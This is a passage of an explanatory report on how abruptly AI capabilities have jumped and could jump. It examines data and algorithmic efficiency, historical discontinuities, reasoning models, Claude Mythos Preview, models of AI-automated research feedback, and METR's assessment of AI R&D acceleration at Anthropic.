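The experiment supports Millidge for small models and easy tests, but his claim was about much larger models. Data quality matters a lot for a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb mediocre text and may suffer if strict filtering leaves too little to learn from. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering becomes less valuable as compute grows, until the best choice is not to filter at all. The experiment also didn't count the role of newer recipes in making very large training runs possible, which may be their main contribution. It left out synthetic data and data from human experts, however, so it could have underestimated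 the benefit of better data.

Gundlach thinks people often confuse better data with better use of data. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on a benchmark with about a tenth as much training text. But OpenAI had probably shown GPT-2 the same text many times, which is inefficient, and had not chosen the best balance between model size and amount of data. Gundlach guesses that better text accounted for only a 2× to 4× improvement. He is more willing to credit data for gains on specialized tests, such as advanced mathematics.

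Specialized gains matter most for the programming scenario, because training on a set of well-chosen programming problems could make a model much better at programming without making it a more efficient learner in general.

### One-off optimizations and distillation

Byrnes has a different explanation for the high estimates from inside AI companies. He thinks better learning algorithms have contributed less than 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer. Amodei's guess of 4× a year would come to about 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes doesn't find credible. He suspects that much of the claimed gain comes from optimizations for particular chips and training setups. These can save a lot of money, but the gains are limited because no chip can do useful work more than 100% of the time. They're also easy to count twice. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they're harder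 to coordinate, and then works to get it back, it may record a software gain on top of the growth in compute.

Byrnes checks his account against Karpathy's nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. He divides the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from data. He chose these factors to show that his account can reach the right total, rather than measuring them. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models.

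The speedrun gives Byrnes's argument limited support. Gundlach found that nearly all of its gains came from doing fewer operations, and that running the same operations faster contributed only about 1.1×. But the contest began with well-optimized software, which already included much of the earlier gain from faster execution. Gundlach estimates that faster execution contributed 2.25× from 2019 to 2024, which is close to Byrnes's guess, but the data are very noisy. Faster execution also can't explain the gains estimated from published models, because those estimates are based on operation counts, which don't change when the same operations run faster.

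Distillation might explain some of those estimates, since it lets a model catch up using so little compute. Byrnes thinks it is the main reason that the inference compute needed for a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Each time the best models improve, the small models distilled from them can improve too. But distillation is unlikely to account for all the measured progress in training. Ho notes that some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress.

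### Jumps on a fixed stock of chips

If the largest gains appear only at greater scale, the chips already installed limit how much a developer can suddenly gain from a known method. Suppose a method's advantage grows with compute as the transformer's did, with an exponent of 0.417. Making that advantage ten times larger would take about 250 times as much compute (10^(1/0.417) ≈ 250). Running the same chips four times as long would make it only 1.8 times larger. No developer could increase the advantage tenfold this way within months without a great many new chips.

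The limit doesn't apply in the same way to an undiscovered method. If everyone were still using LSTMs, the first company to try a transformer at today's scale could become thousands of times more efficient on its existing chips. Forethought, like Hanson, thinks more compute can bring new improvements within reach. If so, the history of AI at smaller scales would be a poor guide to how large the next discovery could be.

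Forethought also explains why such a discovery is unlikely to stay hidden for long. As compute grows, a scale-dependent method's advantage becomes so large that even a clumsy version beats competing methods. Somebody would probably notice the method when it gave a 3× or 10× gain, long before the gain reached 1,000×. A huge gain could arrive all at once only if researchers overlooked the method at every smaller scale where it helped, or if it were useless up to some threshold and then improved very steeply.

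Finding improvements takes compute too. Josephson expects companies with more chips to keep an advantage, because they can test ideas at scales where the important ones begin to work. He also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) partly supports Davidson. Of 36 improvements behind two leading open models, about half took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips. But Barnett counts only the published experiments, leaving out failures and the later work that proved a method at full scale. An idea first developed with little compute can still need a very large training run to show how much it helps.

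Better data could avoid part of this limit, since a developer can train on it with the same chips. Ho observes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms. But good data takes time to produce. Filtering can only select from existing text, and generating artificial data uses some of the same chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it.

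## How large the biggest single jumps have been

Average rates and small experiments don't show how often a technology leaps far ahead of its own trend. Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for such leaps, partly to judge how likely one is in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of the tallest building to the rating of the best chess program.

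AI Impacts counts how many years the previous rate of progress would have needed to deliver the same gain, and then subtracts the time since the last record. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A technology has been gaining 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new invention reaches 800:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

The invention has arrived 95 years early.

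The search found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred. Many were in trends too sparse or noisy to predict the next point. After those were excluded, ten events remained that each put some trend more than a century ahead. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump of roughly 7,000 years.

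Jumps of this size happened about once per thousand years in the average trend, but they accounted for 14% of all the progress. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

### Which cases, and which yardstick

These frequencies are almost certainly too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts did not try to sample technologies at random. It collected about ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora and a cash bounty, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends, and then studied the cases that looked promising and had usable data. The group treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

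The choice of metric matters just as much. The first Atlantic cable was a jump of about 2,000 years in the time needed to send 140 characters. But it took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of an explosion of a given size. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. An employer deciding whether to replace a programmer cares about the cost of working software, and jumps seem to be rarer on measures that broad.

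The result can also depend on the curve. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating toward a limit, which fits the data for British warships better. (The ship lost money for years, and it apparently took four decades for anyone to build a bigger one.)

The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. It was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the 1,600 miles. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Similarly, an AI can't do the indivisible programming job described earlier until its weakest skill is good enough, however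 good its other skills are.

But a ten-year threshold is very high for AI. At 3× a year, ten years of progress is a gain of about 59,000×, whereas the scenario could start with a gain of 10× or 100×. The jumps that matter here are those of one to five years, and the study provides little evidence about how common they are.

It did include two trends in AI, and neither had a ten-year jump. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, which had just two years of earlier data. Chess has a much longer record, and its one visible jump is smaller than it looks. AI Impacts first dated the jump on the Swedish list of chess ratings to 2007 and estimated it at a little over five years. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* later dated it to 2008 and estimated it at four years. When a strong new program, Rybka 3, joined the list, the testers also moved some programs to a much faster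 computer. The average program gained 120 points, and the jump was bigger by roughly the same amount on this list than on lists that hadn't changed their hardware. At the usual 50 points a year, 120 points is 2.4 years of progress, so better software probably accounts for only the other two or three years.

### The transformer

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth almost two years of algorithmic progress. With required compute halving every 8.4 months, that is a gain of about 7×. They estimate that the Chinchilla rule, which corrected the balance between model size and data, was worth 8 to 16 months. Both figures are rough, since their method is unreliable for single innovations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much larger gain from the transformer, 352× for a large training run in 2023, but only because its advantage grew as training runs got larger.

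The transformer also took years to have much effect outside research. It was introduced in 2017 for translation, GPT-2 followed in 2019, and ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In between, developers had to write new software, learn how to train the new models at scale and pay for far larger training runs. A company that made a comparable discovery today would move faster because it already has the chips and the customers. Even so, a gain equivalent to two years of ordinary progress can take more than two years to have its effect in practice.

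### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from its reasoning training. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models. From this curve, they estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions without the new training.

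The efficiency gains from reasoning ranged from 1× to 100× across three tests of science and mathematics, for both Claude and OpenAI models, with a central estimate of about 10×. That equals 2.1 years of progress at a normal rate of 3× a year, with a range from zero to 4.2 years. Training compute itself probably increased by less than 20%. On those tests, reasoning may have been a bigger advance than the transformer.

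Ho and Berg list several reasons for doubt. They had few models to fit, and they had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and found that better training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If each contributes half of a 10× gain on a logarithmic scale, training alone provides about 3.2×, or roughly one year of progress.

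The other half requires extra computation every time the model runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor even without extended thinking. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as much text. A fixed stock of chips could therefore do far fewer tasks with the better model, at least until someone made it more efficient. This was the largest recent jump in AI, but it would have been poorly suited to replacing millions of people with the chips available at the time.

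The gains were also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no benefit. For example, reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction. The gains were largest where a computer can check the answer, which includes much of programming.

### A jump or a faster trend?

Grace noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Reasoning models seem to fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). The best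 description was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast as other models.

Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data can't show whether there was a distinct jump. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies haven't trained them to work under those limits. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

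Ho and colleagues, in the study that combined 38 benchmarks, date the acceleration to April 2024, several months before o1. Their capability score rose by 0.352 a year before that date and by 0.689 a year after it. These rates let us measure the arrival of reasoning models by what the models could do rather than by the compute they saved. The best model on their list in June 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81, and in September o1-mini reached 2.16. That gain of 0.35 would have taken about a year at the old rate but took about three months, so the jump was worth about nine months of progress. At the faster rate, the same gain would have taken about six months, so the jump was worth only about three.

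Nine months is much less than 2.1 years mainly because the two figures use different baselines. The 2.1 years compares the gain with progress in software alone. The nine months, which is what an employer would have noticed, compares it with everything that was improving AI, including the rapid growth of training compute.

Researchers can also easily see an acceleration that isn't there. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. With moderate noise, it could detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But on data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

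### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it only to selected partners because it is skilled at breaking into computer systems. Many people took the model as evidence of a sudden leap. It is a good test case because several groups have tried to measure the jump and they disagree.

Anthropic's system card for the model uses the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. The index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its older models and another to its recent ones. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the researchers put the break. The range is wide, as one would expect when the result depends so heavily on one new model. That model's score also had large error bars, because few benchmarks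 were still hard enough to test it.

Later that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported the distance from the old trend. Its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line:

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

That trend contains only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, compared Mythos Preview with models from all companies, using public scores to estimate its position on Epoch AI's index. The model came out one to two months ahead, though the estimates with the lowest ranges were compatible with no jump. The comparison somewhat favors Mythos Preview because it dates the model from its announcement, when the public couldn't use it, but dates other models from their general release.

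The programming benchmarks in the same analysis give widely different results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend. But scores on that test had barely moved for almost a year, so any progress would have looked like a large jump. The model also solved more than half of the problems OpenAI had found faulty, which suggests that it reproduced some solutions from its training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer and better test, it was about three months ahead, though memorized solutions may have raised that score too.

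Anthropic claimed the most about cybersecurity. *How good is Mythos?* found almost no jump in that area, with a median of 0.75 months. A month later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the jump at seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13. Epoch AI used about fifteen benchmarks, including new ones that the best models were still far from mastering. It also separated the version that partners received in April from a weaker early version that some testers had used. Its estimate is therefore better, at least for writing attacks that exploit a known weakness, which is what most of the benchmarks measure.

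Reports of serious new software weaknesses from 21 large organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A sudden rise like this can come from more spending as well as greater ability, and Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, got one minor weakness and four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search.

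### Why Mythos was ahead

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds two explanations most plausible. One is that the result was partly a fluke, or that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals on Epoch AI's index. That would explain why the jump shrinks from five months to one or two when other companies' models are included.

The other is that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Suppose it also had five times as much training compute as its predecessor. In the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so the extra compute would add

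0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27

At 0.689 a year, that takes just under five months, almost exactly the jump Anthropic reported. The match is partly luck, since the slopes for individual model families give three to six months, and Anthropic's index uses a different scale. But more compute could explain the entire jump, in which case Mythos Preview is not evidence of a jump in efficiency.

Anthropic gives another reason. It attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, and says it interviewed the people involved to check that AI hadn't contributed much. It keeps the details secret, although it gave outside reviewers more information. Better methods and more compute could both have contributed, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each did.

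Later results suggest a one-off gain. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, at a much lower price, and was only about one point above the old trend. A new method that worked equally well at every size should have lifted the cheaper model too, unless Anthropic hadn't had time to apply it. *AI software progress* lists 166 as the highest score on Epoch AI's index by mid-September, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was about five points above the estimates for Mythos Preview about five months earlier, compared with the six points expected at the usual 14 a year. The index as a whole had returned to roughly its old pace, although METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, later found faster progress within the company on well-specified tasks.

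### The jumps side by side

| Advance | Measure | Jump size |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in labeling images | A few years, on a very short trend |
| Chess programs, 2007–2008 | Rating of the best program | 4 to 5 years, about half of it from hardware |
| Transformer, 2017 | Training efficiency | Almost 2 years |
| Chinchilla rule, 2022 | Training efficiency | 8 to 16 months |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Training efficiency, at a normal 3× a year | 2.1 years (0 to 4.2) |
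| Reasoning models, 2024 | Combined benchmark score | 9 months on the old trend, 3 on the new one |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | AECI, Anthropic's models only | 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | ECI, all companies | 1 to 2 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | 7 months (3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | 3 months (1 to 5) |

The largest jumps reported for language models are in efficiency alone. Measured by what the models could do, the jumps were all worth less than a year of progress. These cases are also the ones people noticed, so most ordinary releases were probably closer to the trend.

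### What a short record can and can't rule out

On these central estimates, no advance in the nine years since the transformer has been worth three or more years of progress. This is good evidence that such jumps are uncommon. If there were a 50% chance of one each year, the chance of seeing none in nine years would be only 0.2%.

It is weak evidence against rare ones. If the chance were 5% a year, or once every twenty years on average, nine quiet years would still be more likely than not:

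0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

Even if the chance of such a jump were 28% a year, nine years would pass without one one time in twenty. These calculations assume that the chance is the same every year and that one year doesn't affect the next. Either assumption could be wrong, particularly if AI begins to do much of the research.

Another approach is to estimate how often large jumps happen from how often small ones do. Grace suggests this but hasn't tried it. It requires knowing how quickly jumps become rarer as they get larger, and there are too few jumps to tell. Suppose a jump worth at least one year comes along every three years. If doubling the size makes jumps a quarter as common, one worth at least four years comes every 48 years. If each additional year of size makes them ten times rarer, one comes every 3,000 years. Under either assumption, we would expect nine years to contain about three jumps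 worth at least one year and probably none worth at least four, so the record so far is little help in choosing between them.

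## Whether AI research by AI could make progress abrupt

People did most of the research behind the jumps described so far. If AI takes over that research, each improvement in software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which can find the next improvement sooner. With enough of this feedback, many years of ordinary progress could happen in months without any single great discovery. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even without more hardware.

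Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear reactor fits AI research by AI much better than it fits ordinary inventions, because such research, like a reactor, has a threshold above which it keeps speeding up.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Better software means more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds research up. But people find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work, which slows research down. The returns parameter, r, shows which effect is stronger. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once:

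efficiency after effort doubles = 2^r × efficiency before

Doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

Turning this around, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency once. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so the work goes twice as fast:

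time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and when r is below 1, each is slower.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and therefore two months, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows down. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the required number of papers then keeps growing by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and any number of doublings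 fits into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but nobody knows how far away they are.

The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time until software is 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | about 10 months |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 5 months |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | about 4 months |
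| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5, 4.7 | about 2½ months |

At 3× a year, a 32-fold gain takes a little over three years. In the top row, it takes ten months, even though progress is slowing down the whole time. A fast start is therefore enough to produce a burst of progress that an employer would notice, even without the r above 1 that an explosion in the strict sense requires.

### Estimates from past research

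Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and got a central estimate of 1.4 for r. That implies that cumulative effort doubled about every 12.6 months (1.4 × 9).

The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so image recognition could have been on either side of the threshold. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for a type of logic problem. A preliminary analysis suggested that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

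Most of these numbers are above 1, but the number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, since it ignores how good they are. The image-recognition estimate also measures how efficiently models are trained, while the number of AI researchers a chip can support depends on how efficiently they run. A more serious problem is that human researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, whereas AI researchers in a software explosion would be working with a fixed supply of chips.

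### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to put numbers on the whole process. Their simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, compute stays constant and AI does all the research. Leaving out some constants, their equations are

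dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is how good the software is, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. R is the total research input, which combines the labor of the AI researchers (L) with the compute available for experiments (C). The exponent α sets how much labor matters relative to compute. λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The last equation creates a feedback loop, because better software means more research labor.

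In this model r = λα/β. Each doubling of S multiplies the time the next doubling takes by 2^(β − λα), so progress speeds up when r is above 1, as before. Davidson and Houlden also assume that software has a ceiling, so they lower r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

They had to guess three quantities:

| Quantity | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
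| How much faster software improves once AI does all the research, compared with 2020–2024 | 2× to 32× | 8× |
| Returns parameter r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the ceiling, as a gain in efficiency | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ | not given |

They then ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Total AI progress, at the recent rate | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
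|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of total progress here includes the usual contribution from more compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone has to make six years of progress at its recent pace to produce three years of total progress. For scale, three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and the reasoning model o3.

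Much of the result comes from the initial speed-up. If software improved six times as fast for a year, without accelerating further, that would already be three years of total progress. The central value of 8× would give four years. Whether r is slightly above or below 1 matters much more for the ten-year outcome, because that requires progress to keep accelerating for a long time before software nears its ceiling.

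Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. How far efficiency can rise before it reaches a limit is especially uncertain. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and the rest of their range is largely guesswork about how much better than people a learning system could be. The simulation also assumes smooth trends. It leaves out the possibility that automated researchers discover an entirely new approach, as Byrnes expects people to do, and the possibility that current methods stop producing gains.

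According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion could continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That limit would still allow a large jump, since one order of magnitude is a tenfold gain. If the gain arrived within months, it would be as large as the one from reasoning models and much more sudden.

AI could also speed up AI research without causing an explosion. The 2026 model by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, which METR's *Notes* summarize, covers both how AI may accelerate the research and whether the feedback could sustain itself. A company could get a large, lasting speed-up from AI and still have an r below 1.

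### What could slow the loop

Experiments need chips, and the supply of chips is fixed in this scenario. Suppose the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition comes from years when the number of researchers and their compute grew equally fast. If compute then stops growing, only the labor part of the research input still increases, and r falls to 1.4 × α. It stays above 1 only if α is greater than 0.71, meaning labor matters more than twice as much as compute. If the two matter equally, r is 0.7, the slowest row in the table of doublings. Davidson and Houlden lowered their range to account for fixed compute, but also raised it because AI researchers would become more capable as well as more numerous.

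Their equation for R also assumes that labor can always make up for missing compute, though less and less efficiently. With α at 0.5, a hundred times as much labor gives ten times the research input. This assumption may be optimistic, because if researchers can't judge an idea without a large training run, extra researchers may produce ideas that nobody can test. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. But this helps less if the benefits of many improvements appear only at large scale, as the experiments on transformers suggest. Scale dependence may also have inflated past estimates of r, because some of the measured gain in efficiency would disappear if training runs stopped growing.

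Research is also hard to divide among many workers because, as Sandberg pointed out, many steps have to wait for earlier results. AI researchers would have the same problem, but it may be less severe because they can be faster as well as more numerous. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, 30 AI researchers replace each person and each thinks 30 times as fast, so together they do 900 times as much thinking. The extra speed shortens the time between one idea and the next, although experiments may take as long as ever.

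Overlapping work weakens the feedback, so progress speeds up less when r is above 1 and slows down less when r is below 1. In the simple formula, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling take 89% as long as the last. If the combined exponent λα is 0.5, the same r makes each doubling take 94% as long.

Training runs take time too, often months. At the central speed-up of 8×, a doubling that used to take six months takes about 23 days. In the three months a training run might last, researchers would find four doublings' worth of improvements that the model in training couldn't fully use. This slows the loop, because the AI researchers are always somewhat out of date. It also makes progress lumpier, because the next model would include all four doublings, a 16-fold gain in a single release.

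Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training runs. For example, a 16-fold gain could cut the compute for the next run to a quarter and still leave a fourfold gain for capability. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need no new run. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining time to their model, their broad conclusion stayed the same.

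The first AI able to do all the research might also be slow and expensive to run. A company with enough chips to train a leading model can run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But Eth and Davidson point out that if each copy needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, even 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The feedback would then start weak and strengthen as the software became cheaper to run.

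People could also slow progress down. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI researchers have done, check that the new models are safe or consult lawyers. An AI company that did any of this carefully might spend weeks on a step that the simulation completes in days.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these models describe a time when AI does all AI research. The best evidence about the present comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, an effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

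Anthropic gave METR more access to its research data than any outside group had reported getting from an AI company. According to METR's list, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, figures on code and AI spending, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

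METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3× or 3×.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own benchmark index, the AECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

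Unreleased models affect this estimate a lot. Anthropic's own figure, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7×. METR's is higher because it includes newer internal models, three of which finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express reports. The scores of these later models make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. As thezvi notes, one could still argue this from public models alone.

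METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute still grew, but not at a faster rate than before, so software must account for the change. If half of ordinary progress comes from compute, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software progress must have tripled for total progress to double:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

The tripling depends on that assumed half, but if compute contributes anything, software progress must have sped up by more than the headline figure.

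METR attributes most of the present acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls this a very uncertain guess. If it is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Epoch AI notes that the earlier acceleration with reasoning models coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and inference compute. People had thought of those methods, so a faster pace alone doesn't show that AI is doing the research.

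Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and makes few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. So far, then, AI has only partly automated AI research, and people still choose and direct most of it.

Evidence from individual workers is harder to interpret. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the company's speed. If the answers were accurate, they would illustrate the bottlenecks described earlier, since a twelvefold increase in personal productivity would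 have only doubled the pace of progress. Kwa (2026) argued from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgment on the central question far more than METR says is ideal.

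Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate Anthropic analysis within weeks.

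The secret evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its staff disagreed. The benchmark result also depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, reasonable alternatives give anything from 1.1× to 2.9×. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been misleadingly low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

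METR lists several ways it could be overestimating the acceleration. The AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which are the tasks AI companies can most easily train their models on. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects. The focus on verifiable tasks is less of a problem for estimating AI's effect on programmers than on lawyers or managers, but it leaves out deciding what to build and judging whether the result is good.

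Anthropic had been more reserved in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

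METR separately reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The assessment covers only Anthropic, which may be ahead of its rivals in using AI for research. The acceleration across the industry may be smaller, judging by the 1.4× figure for all developers.

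### Forecasts so far

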